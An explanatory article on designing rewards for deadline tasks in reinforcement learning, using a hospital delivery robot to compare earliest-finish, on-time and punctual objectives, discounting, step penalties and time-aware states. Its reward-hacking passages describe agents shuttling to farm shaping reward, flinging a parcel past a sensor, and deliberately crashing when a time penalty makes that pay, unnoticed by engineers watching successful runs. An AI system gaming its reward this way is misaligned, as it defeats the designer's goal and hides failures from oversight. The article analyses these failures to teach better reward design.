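# Rewards for meeting deadlines in reinforcement learning

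## What a deadline asks of a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that the designer attaches to events to represent the task. Many tasks have a deadline, and whoever sets it usually doesn't care how early the work is finished. Yet designers often convey the deadline by giving the agent more reward the sooner it finishes. The agent may then take risks to finish earlier than anyone needs.

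Suppose a robot carries medicines across a hospital site. A parcel leaves the depot at minute 0, and the ward needs it by minute 30, when the patient's treatment starts with or without it.

### The agent, its policy and its return

Once a minute (one time step), the robot observes its situation: where it is, how much charge it has and whether the parcel is still upright. Then it acts by driving on, turning, waiting or handing the parcel over. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. A policy may set one action for each situation or assign probabilities to several actions.

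The standard model of such a problem is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by five items: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next step depends only on the current state and action. If the robot stands at the lift and presses the button, its chance of being one floor up a minute later doesn't depend on how it got to the lift. Where the past does matter, the designer has to put the relevant part of it into the state. With a deadline, the state has to include the time left, because the same spot in a corridor is worth much more with 20 minutes left than with two.

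One complete attempt at the task is an *episode*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over it, counted from step $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, shrinks rewards more the further in the future they lie. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that arrives ten steps later than another of the same size counts for about 35% as much. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when an episode could go on forever. It also favors earlier rewards over later ones, and Ding describes $\gamma$ as representing "the value of time". When an episode has a fixed maximum length, the sum is finite without discounting, so the designer can set $\gamma$ to 1. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) make this point in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* and add that practitioners commonly keep $\gamma$ below 1 anyway.

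The *value* of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy, $v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$. Learning consists of finding policies with higher value. The central idea, according to Ding, is that the designer specifies the agent's goal and leaves open how it should behave. This makes the method useful, but it also means that a small mistake in the reward can matter a lot, because the robot's route depends on every part of the reward, including the parts that the designer didn't think hard about.

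### Three meanings of "be quick"

Let $\tau$ be the step at which the robot completes the delivery, and let the reward be a function of $\tau$. At least three differently shaped functions could express the instruction "be quick."

Under an *earliest-finish objective*, which some papers call ASAP, the robot should finish as quickly as possible. The curve falls from the start, so each minute of delay lowers the reward. This suits a robot bringing a defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest.

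Under an *on-time objective*, the robot should finish by the deadline $T$, and all finishing times up to $T$ are equally good. The curve is flat up to $T$ and zero afterwards. The medicine due at minute 30 is an example.

Under a *punctual objective*, the robot should finish as close as possible to a set time $T$, so the curve peaks at $T$. If the parcel holds a vaccine that spoils outside a fridge, and the nurse with the fridge key comes by at minute 30, a delivery at minute 12 is too early and counts as a failure.

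These curves also apply outside robotics. In *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks*, Breese and Horvitz (2013) used them for a computer that must decide how long to prepare a calculation before running it. They model a deadline at time $a$ by a step function, $V(t) = k$ for $t \le a$ and 0 otherwise. For more general kinds of urgency, they let the value be a polynomial in the finishing time. The simplest useful case is a straight falling line. Their "target" model is the strictest form of the punctual objective, in which a result is worthless unless it arrives exactly at $a$. This may happen when machines share a narrow communication channel and have to coordinate tightly.

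Some invented numbers show how far the curves pull apart. Suppose the robot can cross a crowded courtyard in 12 minutes, with a 95% chance of getting there without hitting anybody or breaking the parcel. A service corridor takes 25 minutes and raises that chance to 99%. The robot could also take the corridor and wait outside the ward for five minutes before handing over. A failed delivery earns nothing, and there is no discounting. Let the earliest-finish reward be $60 - \tau$, the on-time reward 1 up to minute 30, and the punctual reward 10 at minute 30, less one for each minute early or late and never below zero. The expected rewards are then:

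| Plan | Finish | Earliest-finish | On-time | Punctual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtyard | minute 12 | 45.6 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Corridor | minute 25 | 34.7 | 0.99 | 5.0 |
| Corridor, then wait | minute 30 | 29.7 | 0.99 | 9.9 |

Under the earliest-finish reward, the courtyard is better by a wide margin, and it would remain better until the chance of an accident there reached nearly 28%. Under the on-time reward, the corridor is better and the wait makes no difference, while under the punctual reward the wait is worthwhile.

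How much risk the agent accepts under the falling curve depends on the curve's slope relative to its height. With $1000 - \tau$ in place of $60 - \tau$, the corridor beats the courtyard by about 965 to 939. So a reward for earliness doesn't always produce reckless driving, but it always determines how much risk the agent will take to save a minute. A designer who only meant "by half past" probably never worked out that trade-off.

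The three objectives can apply to the same robot, building and clock. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a paper on agents with limited computing power, bases its definition of a deadline on this separation between objective and environment. It treats deadlines mainly as constraints on the utility function, which sets how much each outcome is worth. A task has a fixed deadline if the decisive action yields the same utility at any time before the deadline and actions after that change nothing. The paper contrasts this with a starter's pistol, which also marks a moment on the clock but puts different constraints on acting before and after it.

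### Proper completion by time T

"Finish" still needs a definition. For the hospital robot, proper completion means that the parcel is at the right ward, its contents are intact, and the robot has hit nobody on the way. Let $\tau$ be the first step at which all of this holds, and let it be infinite if that never happens. The on-time objective is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\tau \le T).$$

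Maximising the probability of proper completion by $T$ is the same as maximising the expected reward under the flat curve. The reward is 1 for proper completion by $T$ and 0 otherwise, so its expected value equals that probability. Breese and Horvitz derive this for their computer. If it spends $t_r$ on preparation and the calculation then takes an uncertain time $t_e$, the expected value is $k$ times the probability that $t_e$ is no longer than the time left, $a - t_r$. The same calculation would apply to the robot if it could stand in the depot and plan. A minute of planning would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of finishing the drive in the time left.

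The same reward, $R(t) = 1$ if $t \le T$, appears in statistical work on tests that an analyst may stop at any moment. There, finishing means having enough data to reject a hypothesis. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) notes that this reward does not favour rejecting before the deadline over rejecting at it.

The probability of success can also be built up one step at a time. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Deadline-Safe Reach-Avoid Control Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, write $P_\pi(s, t)$ for the chance of reaching the target from state $s$ within $t$ steps:

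$$P_\pi(s,t) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} \mathcal{P}(s' \mid s,a)\, P_\pi(s', t-1).$$

The robot's chance of success from where it is now is the average of its chances from wherever it may be one minute later, with one minute less to go. The calculation starts from the cases where the chance is known. It is 1 once the robot has delivered the parcel properly, and 0 once it has hit somebody, broken the parcel, or run out of time with the parcel still on board. Delivery and accident are *absorbing states*, which the agent cannot leave.

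Even with a flat curve, the on-time objective favours setting off at once if the lift sometimes breaks down, because doing so raises the probability of arriving by minute 30. *Slack*, the time between the fastest possible finish and the deadline, can absorb such delays. The objective stops favouring speed only where more speed no longer raises the probability of arriving on time.

The flat curve also doesn't make the robot careful in every situation. Suppose a locked gate has delayed it and 15 minutes remain. The corridor takes 25 minutes, so it has no chance of success. Under the on-time objective, the courtyard is now the better plan, and would be even if the robot had a nine in ten chance of running somebody over there. Pardo and colleagues note that an agent whose objective stops at a time limit may learn riskier actions as the limit approaches. *R2L* (2025), a paper on learning to arrive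 within a time budget, describes the same pattern in route choice, where the agent takes the most direct paths when little time remains and sometimes longer or safer ones when the budget is large.

In the courtyard case, $J(\pi)$ scores a late parcel and an injured pedestrian alike, as failures worth zero. Liu and colleagues explicitly treat a collision as being as bad as a missed deadline. That might be fine for a motor, but it almost certainly isn't for a robot among patients, and the designer then has to add a separate penalty for harm or limit its probability.

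### A real deadline and a training cut-off

Training episodes have to stop at some step $T$, either because the task itself has a deadline or because engineers set a limit for convenience. When the treatment starts at minute 30 and the parcel loses its worth, the limit is part of the task. But if the robot is practising deliveries with no deadline in a simulator, its engineers might reset it after 200 steps so that it doesn't run indefinitely, even though a parcel that arrived at step 201 would still be useful.

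Gymnasium, a widely used software library of practice environments, uses separate terms for two kinds of ending. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, part of the library's documentation, defines *termination* as an ending that is part of the task, such as success, failure or a built-in time limit, and *truncation* as an ending imposed from outside the task.

The difference matters because of how most agents learn. They don't wait for the whole return to come in. After each step they correct their estimate for the state they have just left, using the reward $r$ plus their own estimate for the next state $s'$. The name for this is bootstrapping, and the figure towards which the estimate moves is

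$$y = r + \gamma\, \hat{v}(s').$$

When the task itself ends, no more reward can follow, so the learning target is $y = r$. If training only cuts the episode short, the agent would have carried on and earned more, so the target has to keep its second term, the estimate of future reward.

Engineers can mistake a cut-off for a real deadline, or a real deadline for a cut-off. If they treat the cut-off as a real ending, a robot two metres from the ward at step 200 is treated as having no chance of success, although the same position at step 50 was treated as near-certain success. Pardo and colleagues show that such conflicting updates leave the agent with an inaccurate average of the two estimates. If the engineers instead treat a real deadline as a cut-off, a robot still carrying its parcel at minute 30 gets credit for the delivery it would have made at minute 33. The objective then no longer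 includes the deadline, even though every episode still stops at minute 30.

This confusion was normal for some time. Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, used to report both endings through a single signal, `done`, and recorded the difference only in a side field that many programmers didn't know about. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* describes a check of the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a popular learning algorithm) on 21 July 2022. Only one of the four handled the two endings correctly. Since version 0.26, the library has reported `terminated` and `truncated` separately.

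One task can have both a real deadline and a time limit used only for training. Engineers might train the hospital robot, which has a 30-minute deadline, in ten-minute segments so that it sees more of the site. At minute 10, its learning rule should use the estimated value of its position with 20 minutes left, and at minute 30 it should count no future value. To tell the two limits apart, engineers can ask whether finishing one step later would still be worth anything to the person who set the task.

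### Reward shaping and reward hacking

The on-time reward comes only once, at the end, and an untrained robot that moves more or less at random will hardly ever reach the ward. Nearly every attempt earns zero, so the learning algorithm has no information about which attempts were better. Designers therefore use *reward shaping*, which adds intermediate rewards, such as a small reward for every metre the robot moves closer to the ward, so that even failed attempts provide information.

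But the added payments also count towards the return, so they may change which policy earns the most. A *misspecified reward* ranks policies differently from how the designer would. Suppose the robot gets a point for each metre it moves closer and loses nothing for each metre it moves back. A policy that shuttles up and down the corridor until minute 30 can then earn far more than one that delivers the parcel.

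*Reward hacking* means gaining reward in a way that fails the task the reward was meant to represent. Examples are the shuttling robot and a robot that flings the parcel through the ward door because the sensor on the door frame registers it as delivered. Liu and colleagues also apply the term to a reward that merely ranks a fast policy above a slower one when both meet the deadline. Distinguishing these cases is useful because a robot that crosses the courtyard under a falling reward and arrives safely at minute 12 has done its job, even though its reward was misspecified. If it knocks somebody down on the way, the same reward has led to a failure.

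Training makes behavior that earns reward more frequent, and shuttling up and down the corridor earned a lot of reward, so the robot needed no cunning to hack it.

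## How common rewards come to favour finishing early

The reward of $60 - \tau$ in the hospital example explicitly rewarded the robot for being early. Designers can also create a preference for earliness unintentionally. They may give a reward of 1 for an on-time delivery and 0 for a late one, which matches the on-time objective exactly, and then add a discount factor, subtract a small penalty at each step, or end the episode as soon as the robot succeeds or fails. These common practices can lead the robot to choose a fast route over one that is more likely to meet the deadline.

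### Two routes to the ward

Suppose the robot again has 30 minutes and can choose between two new routes. Route A uses a lift and takes 10 minutes on four trips out of five, on average. On the other trips, the lift stalls at minute 10, just short of the ward's floor, and holds the robot for another 50 minutes, so the trip takes 60 minutes. Route B is a ramp that always takes 25 minutes.

Route A has a mean time of $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 60 = 20$ minutes, compared with 25 for route B, but its chance of being on time is only 0.8, compared with 1 for B. The episode ends on delivery or at minute 30, whichever comes first. If the only reward is 1 for an on-time delivery, the expected return is 0.8 for A and 1 for B, so the robot takes B, the ramp.

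### Discounting the success reward

Now let the reward shrink by a factor $\gamma$ for each minute before it arrives. Route A is worth $0.8\,\gamma^{10}$ and route B is worth $\gamma^{25}$. A wins when

$$0.8\,\gamma^{10} > \gamma^{25}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \gamma < 0.8^{1/15} \approx 0.985.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the ramp still has the higher expected discounted return, 0.78 compared with 0.72 for the lift. At $\gamma = 0.98$ the lift's return is higher, 0.65 compared with 0.60, so the robot takes the lift and misses the deadline on one trip in five.

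The threshold applies per minute, but designers usually set $\gamma$ per time step. If the robot's software chose an action every second, the threshold would be about 0.99975 per step. A discount factor of 0.99, which looks mild, would then cut the reward by about 45% for every minute of delay, and the robot would take the lift. So a designer who shortens the time step without adjusting $\gamma$ makes the agent more impatient.

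One argument for discounting in Gao's (2021) lecture notes, *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, is that tomorrow might not come. Under this interpretation, $\gamma = 0.9$ means a 10% chance of not reaching the next state. For the robot, $\gamma = 0.98$ would mean that every outstanding delivery has a 2% chance of being cancelled each minute. The lift would then be the better choice, since 65% of deliveries would succeed by lift and 60% by ramp. But the ward doesn't cancel deliveries like this, and the designer probably chose $\gamma$ to make learning stable.

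Discounting also makes the agent favour routes with unpredictable travel times. Suppose there is no deadline and every arrival earns a reward of 1. A route that takes 10 or 40 minutes with equal probability has the same mean time as the ramp, but at $\gamma = 0.98$ it is worth 0.63 and the ramp 0.60. This is because $\gamma^\tau$ falls more slowly as $\tau$ grows, so arriving 15 minutes earlier than average adds more value than arriving 15 minutes later takes away. When a deadline leaves little slack, the agent should instead prefer predictable times, because it matters more to avoid late trips.

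### Charging a cost per step

Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 again and the robot loses $c$ in reward for every minute until the episode ends. This penalty may reflect resources the robot really uses. Gao justifies a small negative reward per move by the time and energy that each move takes. If a minute of the robot's time really is worth 2% as much as the delivery, the robot should take that into account. More often, though, the designer adds the penalty just to discourage delay, and picks a round number for $c$.

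The ramp now returns $1 - 25c$. A successful trip by lift returns $1 - 10c$, and a stalled one costs $30c$, since the episode ends at minute 30. The expected return from A is therefore

$$0.8\,(1 - 10c) + 0.2\,(-30c) = 0.8 - 14c.$$

A beats B when $0.8 - 14c > 1 - 25c$, which means $c > 0.2/11 \approx 0.018$. A penalty of 2% of the success reward is therefore enough to make the robot go to the lift.

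The 14 in that formula is lower than A's mean time of 20 minutes because the charge stops at the deadline, so a stalled trip of 60 minutes is charged for only 30. If the charge continued until the parcel arrived, the comparison would be $0.8 - 20c$ against $1 - 25c$, and A would score higher only above $c = 0.04$. Stopping the charge at the deadline more than halves the value of $c$ at which the robot switches to A, the route that sometimes runs very late.

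A discount and a charge can together change the robot's choice even when each is too weak to do so alone. The robot takes the ramp with $\gamma = 0.99$ and no charge, and also with $c = 0.01$ and no discounting. With both, the lift is worth about 0.60 and the ramp 0.56, so it takes the lift.

### Ending the episode at success or failure

The charge favours the faster route only because the charge stops at delivery. Suppose the engineers kept every episode running to minute 30 and charged $c$ for each minute, whatever had happened. The total charge would then be $30c$ on both routes. The expected return would be $1 - 30c$ for the ramp and $0.8 - 30c$ for the other route, so the robot would take the ramp at any value of $c$.

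An agent receives no reward after an episode ends. If each remaining minute carries a negative reward, the agent therefore gains by ending the episode sooner. A robot that received a small positive reward for each minute of operation would instead gain by delaying the end, so it would wait outside the ward and hand over the parcel at minute 30.

Failure can end an episode too, and this is how a charge meant to encourage prompt delivery may encourage crashing. Close the lift for repairs, so that the ramp is the only way to the ward. Let a crash cost 1 and end the episode after a single step. Delivery returns $1 - 25c$ and an immediate crash returns $-1 - c$. Crashing wins when

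$$-1 - c > 1 - 25c, \quad\text{that is,}\quad c > \tfrac{2}{24} \approx 0.083.$$

At $c = 0.1$ the robot loses 1.5 by delivering the parcel on time and 1.1 by driving into the nearest wall. The 24 minutes of charges outweigh the crash penalty and the reward for success combined, although the designer may have thought a crash penalty of 1 was stiff.

Reopening the lift gives the robot another option, because a stalled robot can also crash. It is stuck at minute 10 with no chance of success and 20 more minutes of charges to come. A crash in the next minute costs it $1 + c$ and waiting costs $20c$, so crashing wins once $c$ exceeds about 0.053. The expected returns of the four plans are:

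| Cost per minute | Ramp | Lift | Lift, crash if it stalls | Crash at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.50 | −1.01 |
| 0.05 | −0.25 | 0.10 | 0.09 | −1.05 |
| 0.10 | −1.50 | −0.60 | −0.42 | −1.10 |
| 0.20 | −4.00 | −2.00 | −1.44 | −1.20 |

As the time penalty rises, the best plan changes from taking the ramp to taking the lift, then to taking the lift and crashing deliberately if it stalls, and finally to crashing at the depot. Under the third plan, most trips can still end in delivery because the robot crashes only if the lift stalls, so an engineer who watched a few successful runs wouldn't notice the deliberate crashes.

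A larger crash penalty helps, but it has to exceed the total time penalty that the robot could avoid by crashing from any position it might reach. At $c = 0.1$, a crash penalty above 1.4 would keep the robot from crashing at the depot when only the ramp is open, but the stalled lift requires one above 1.9. Alternatively, after a crash, the engineers could keep applying the time penalty until minute 30, though not after a delivery, so that crashing would not reduce the total.

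### The bad exit in the textbook grid world

The standard illustration of this effect comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid four squares wide and three high, with one square blocked. The top right square is an exit worth +1, and the square directly below it is an exit worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. An agent that hits a wall stays where it is. Hahsler's *MDP* works through the example with a reward of −0.04 per move and no discounting.

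With that small penalty, the agent takes the longer, safer route. From the third square of the bottom row, it could reach the good exit in three moves, but that route passes the bad exit, and slipping into it ends the episode. The long route takes seven moves. Hahsler's calculation gives it a slightly higher value, 0.651 compared with 0.633 for the short route.

Gao shows how the best policy changes with the reward per move, $R$. When $R$ lies between −0.0221 and 0, the agent takes no risk. In the square beside the bad exit, it repeatedly drives into the blocked square on its other side until it slips up or down. When $R$ lies between −0.4278 and −0.0850, it takes the shortest route to the good exit, even though it may slip into the bad one. Below −1.6284, it generally heads for the nearest exit, even if that exit is worth −1. If $R$ is positive, it avoids both exits forever.

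The policy changes at sharp thresholds for the same reason as in the two-route example. Finding these thresholds is the task in *Exercise 17.7* of AIMA-exercises, an open collection of problems for the textbook, which includes the hint that the value of any fixed policy varies linearly with $R$. The slope of each policy's line is its expected number of steps that receive $R$, and the best policy changes where two lines cross.

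The threshold for the bad exit can be checked this way. From the square beside it, heading for the good exit takes 2.33 moves on average and brings an expected exit reward of 0.75, since some attempts slip into the bad exit. Driving straight into the bad exit takes 1.38 moves and brings −0.82. The two lines cross where

$$0.75 + 2.33R = -0.82 + 1.38R,$$

which, with unrounded figures, is at $R \approx -1.65$. For the third square of the bottom row, where the agent either turns up past the bad exit or carries on around the corner into it, the same method gives about −1.56. Gao's figure lies between the two, so "about −1.6" is a fair summary. Gao also draws the agent beside the bad exit as still turning towards the good one at every $R$ below −1.6284. That holds only down to about −1.65, and at any harsher charge the agent drives straight into the bad exit.

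A penalty of 1.6 per move is extreme next to exits worth +1 and −1, but the grid is tiny. The robot on the ramp, which faces a penalty on each of 25 steps, chose to crash when the penalty was about one-twentieth as large. In a task with thousands of steps, a penalty that looks negligible could have the same effect.

### "ASAP" and "deadline-safe" policies

Rewards for earliness often work, even though they can go this wrong. Liu and colleagues offer an explanation by comparing two sets of policies. They define both sets for a system in which the current state and action fully determine the next state, $s_{i+1} = f(s_i, a_i)$.

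A policy is *deadline-safe* if, from every allowed starting state, it brings the system to the target within $T$ steps and never into an unsafe state:

$$\{s_1, \dots, s_T\} \cap S_{\text{target}} \neq \emptyset \quad\text{and}\quad \{s_1, \dots, s_T\} \cap S_{\text{unsafe}} = \emptyset.$$

A policy is *ASAP* if it reaches the target safely from every allowed starting state and no other safe policy gets there in fewer steps.

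Their first proposition is that the two sets are not always identical, provided that some deadline-safe policy exists. The proof uses a system with two states, A and B, in which the agent starts at A and has to reach B within two steps. It can move at once, or stay for one step and then move. Both policies are deadline-safe, but only the first is ASAP. The second policy takes different actions in A at different times, so the agent needs to know the time. Adding a third state as a detour from A to B would remove that need. Liu and colleagues concede that the proposition looks "a little bit trivial", but say that designers of deadline tasks have overlooked it.

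The second proposition is that every ASAP policy is deadline-safe, again provided that some deadline-safe policy exists. If some policy reaches the target safely within $T$ steps, the shortest safe time is at most $T$, and an ASAP policy achieves that shortest time. An agent that has fully learned to be as fast as possible will therefore meet any deadline that can be met. If no policy can meet the deadline, ASAP policies may still exist, but they are all late.

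Liu and colleagues first define ASAP so that the agent must avoid unsafe states only until it reaches the target, but a deadline-safe policy must avoid them until $T$. A robot that delivered its parcel at minute 12 and ran into a patient at minute 14 would be ASAP under this definition but not deadline-safe. To close this gap in the argument, they change the definition so that an ASAP policy must also stay safe until the deadline.

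Liu and colleagues state both propositions for a Markov decision process, which allows random transitions, but their definitions don't account for randomness. Without randomness, each policy has a single finishing time from each starting state, so the meaning of "fastest" is obvious. Once a policy has a distribution of finishing times, "fastest" has to be defined. The natural choice is the lowest mean, but this makes the second proposition false. Route A has the lowest mean time, but only route B always meets the deadline. Compared with the ramp, the lift saves 15 minutes on 80% of trips and loses 35 on the rest, so on average it gains 12 minutes and loses 7. The 12 minutes gained don't help meet the deadline, because the ramp was on time anyway.

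It helps to compare the chance that each route has finished by a given minute:

| Deadline (minute) | On time by lift | On time by ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 24 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 25 to 59 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 60 or later | 1 | 1 |

The lift is the right choice for a deadline at minute 20 but not for one at minute 30. Its mean time is the same in both cases, so ranking routes by mean time alone cannot give the right choice for both deadlines. If, at every minute, one route were at least as likely as the other to have finished, it would be at least as good for every deadline and its mean time would be no higher. An earliest-finish reward and the on-time objective would then favour the same route. They can favour different routes when the two routes' chances of having finished cross, as they do here at minute 25.

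### When an earliest-finish reward does no harm

A loose deadline is the simplest safe case. If the ward needs the parcel by minute 60, both routes always make it, and the robot loses nothing by taking the lift to save time. A motor-control test by Liu and colleagues provides some support for this. With a deadline of 15 steps, their deadline reward succeeded in 86.5% of cases, against 76.1% for a reward that, by their account, still encourages earliness. With 30 steps, the figures were 100.0% and 99.9%. However, the gap at 15 steps may not come from a preference for earliness. If the simulated motor is as free of randomness as the definitions require, the second proposition implies that a fully trained ASAP policy would meet every deadline that any policy can meet. Some of the gap must then come from imperfect learning.

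Predictable travel times also help. If the lift never stalled, it would take 10 minutes every time and be the right choice for any deadline at minute 10 or later. Small variations are harmless as long as even the slow trips on the faster route finish before the deadline.

Neither condition is enough if the agent can finish sooner by accepting a higher risk of failure. In the earlier example, the crowded courtyard took 12 minutes with a 95% chance of a proper delivery, and the service corridor took 25 minutes with a 99% chance. Both routes are well inside the deadline, and neither travel time varies. If a proper delivery earns a reward of 1, any failure comes at the end of the trip, and each minute carries a penalty of $c$, the courtyard has the higher expected return once $c$ exceeds $0.04/13 \approx 0.003$. That is a sixth of the penalty that made the robot choose the lift. An earliest-finish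 reward is harmless only if the fast policy is about as safe as the slow one.

A designer who can't check all this may still want a slight preference for speed, for instance to stop the robot loitering. The harm this can do is limited. If an on-time delivery earns a reward of 1, each minute carries a penalty of $c$, and nothing else carries a reward, the penalties in an episode total at most $cT$, so the policy with the highest return has a chance of success at most $cT$ below the best available. With $c = 0.001$ and a 30-minute deadline, the difference is at most three percentage points. With discounting alone, the robot's chance of success is at least $\gamma^T$ times the best available, which is 97% of it at $\gamma = 0.999$ per minute but only 74% at $\gamma = 0.99$.

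## Putting the remaining time into the state

A reward that matches the on-time objective exactly can still be hard to learn from if the agent can't observe the time. If the hospital robot is ten minutes from the ward at minute 15, it will earn the on-time reward by driving on. If it is the same distance away at minute 25, it will earn nothing. Without a clock, the robot observes the same thing in both cases.

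The Markov assumption fails here because what happens next depends on how many steps have passed. Pardo and colleagues describe this as a form of *state aliasing*, in which different states look identical to the agent. To a robot without a clock, the time limit is a random event that may end the episode anywhere, and how often it does so in a given place depends on the robot's behaviour. If the robot stays in the depot for whole episodes of $T$ steps, one in every $T$ steps there ends an episode, but if it always leaves at once, none do. So when training changes the robot's behaviour, its earlier estimates become outdated.

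The remedy is to add the remaining time, $n = T - t$, to what the agent observes. The pair $(s, n)$ is called a *time-augmented state*. Pardo and colleagues picture the result as a stack of $T$ ordinary MDPs. In the hospital example, the stack is 30 copies of the building, one for each number of minutes left. Every action takes the robot to a location in the next copy down, and any action in the last copy ends the episode.

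*Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves a more general result for tasks whose rewards change on a schedule. If the state includes a variable with enough information about the schedule, the process is Markov again and its reward function no longer changes over time. The variable has enough information if its next value depends on its present value and not on what the agent did earlier. A countdown meets this condition because $n$ is always followed by $n-1$. But if the ward could bring the deadline forward whenever the patient got worse, the state would also need to include the patient's condition.

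### Working upwards from zero steps left

The recursion that Liu and colleagues use for a fixed policy's chance of finishing on time extends to the best policy and to other rewards. Let $V(s,n)$ be the highest expected return that any policy can get from state $s$ with $n$ steps left. With no steps left, there is nothing more to earn:

$$V(s,0) = 0, \qquad V(s,n) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[\,r(s,a,s',n) + \gamma\, V(s',n-1)\,\bigr].$$

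A designer who knows the transition probabilities $P$ can compute the values for $n=1$, use them to compute the values for $n=2$, and continue up to $n=T$. The best action in each state is the one that attains the maximum, and it may change with $n$. The reward $r$ may also depend on $n$, so the recursion works for on-time, earliest-finish and punctual rewards.

An agent that doesn't know the probabilities can learn the values from experience. After a step with $n$ steps left, which brings reward $r$ and leads to $s'$, it moves its estimate for $(s,n)$ towards

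$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode ends, whether by success, failure or timeout} \\ r + \gamma\, \hat{V}(s',n-1) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This differs from the ordinary learning target only in the $n-1$, which keeps estimates made early in an episode separate from those made late.

Backward calculation was already well established in optimal control. *Reinforcement Learning with Time* (Harada, 1997) had argued for treating time explicitly in reinforcement learning. Pardo and colleagues argued that the field had largely overlooked this, even when designing its popular benchmarks. Current practice goes back to their paper, presented at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning.

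### When to overtake

In one of their test problems, the Queue of Cars, the best action can change as time runs out. A car sits behind a slow queue, nine slots from its exit. At each step, it can stay in the queue, which moves it forward one slot with probability 0.5, or try to overtake, which moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a crash with probability 0.1. A crash ends the episode, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. Pardo and colleagues don't say what happens in the remaining 10% of overtaking attempts, but presumably the car stays where it is.

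Take a car one slot from the exit. With one step left, overtaking succeeds with probability 0.8 and staying in the queue with probability 0.5, so the car should overtake. With two steps left, a car that stays in the queue and doesn't advance still has a last step in which to overtake:

$$\text{safe: } 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.90, \qquad \text{dangerous: } 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.88.$$

Now the safe move is better. It would still be better if the unexplained 10% were failures, since the dangerous move would then be worth only 0.80. The same calculation gives the chances for longer times and for a car two slots away:

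| Steps left | One slot away: safe | One slot away: dangerous | Two slots away: safe | Two slots away: dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | **0.800** | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | **0.900** | 0.880 | 0.400 | **0.640** |
| 3 | **0.950** | 0.890 | 0.770 | **0.784** |
| 4 | **0.975** | 0.895 | **0.867** | 0.838 |

The car should overtake only when it has too little time for the distance left. A penalty for each step would encourage it to overtake even when it has enough time. When the car is one slot from the exit, any penalty above 0.125 per step makes overtaking the better move, however much time is left.

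A driver without a clock must choose its moves with the same probabilities every time it is in a given slot. With three steps left and one slot to cover, its best policy is to overtake about half the time. It then reaches the exit in about 90% of attempts and crashes in about 7%. A driver with a clock waits for two steps and overtakes on the third only if it still has to, so it reaches the exit in 95% of attempts and crashes in 2.5%.

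Pardo and colleagues trained agents on the full nine-slot problem with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps towards actions that did better than expected. With the remaining time as an input, the agent learned to adapt its risk-taking to the time and distance left. Without that input, agents learned various worse strategies, depending on the random numbers used to start training.

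### Two ways to fail without a clock

Without the remaining time in its state, an agent succeeds somewhat less often in the Queue of Cars, but it loses nearly all the reward it could earn in the Last Moment problem. In the Last Moment problem, the agent starts in state A and at each step can either stay there for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of $-1$. The agent should therefore stay in A for $T-1$ steps and jump on the last, for a total reward of 1.

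An agent that sees only "A" can't tell the last step from the others. In the conference paper, Pardo and colleagues wrote that such an agent could do no better than stay put. They corrected this in a later revision for $T=2$, where the agent does best to jump with probability 0.5 at each step. It then has a one in four chance of staying first and jumping second, and every other sequence earns zero, so its expected return is 0.25. In any longer episode, it should never jump, because early jumps lose too much reward.

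Including the remaining time in the state can matter even when the best policy doesn't depend on it. In Pardo and colleagues' two-goal grid world, the agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching the top right corner and 20 for reaching the bottom left. Each move gives a reward of −1, and standing still gives 0. The agent starts in a random square, and the episode ends after three steps or at a goal. The best policy is to head for the closest goal if three moves are enough to reach it, and otherwise to stay put. An agent that can reach a goal in time sets off at once, so its square alone determines what it should do.

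Yet Pardo and colleagues' agent without a clock learned to head for the closest goal even when the goal was out of reach. They trained it with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate for each action in each state and corrects it by bootstrapping, here with $\gamma = 0.99$. In a square that isn't next to a goal, a move ends the episode about a third of the time. In the other cases, the agent credits the move with the value of the next square. Their formula for the learned value simplifies to

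$$v(s) = -1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\,\gamma \max_{s'} v(s').$$

A square next to the larger reward has a value of 49. Two moves away, the formula gives about 31, three moves away about 20, and four moves away about 12. But the agent can't make four moves in three steps, so the true value of that last square is 0, which the agent gets by standing still. The mistake comes from bootstrapping, which passes value from square to square even when the agent can't make all those moves in one episode.

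Pardo and colleagues point out that methods that wait for the complete return avoid this error. These methods would still fail at the Last Moment problem, where no good policy exists unless the state includes the remaining time.

### The clock in standard control tasks

Pardo and colleagues also compared PPO with and without the remaining time as an extra input, on simulated robots that walk, hop, reach or balance. They scaled this input to between −1 and 1. The conference paper includes 19 tasks, and the later revision includes nine. Nearly all the tasks had a limit of 1,000 steps, and they repeated each task with ten random seeds.

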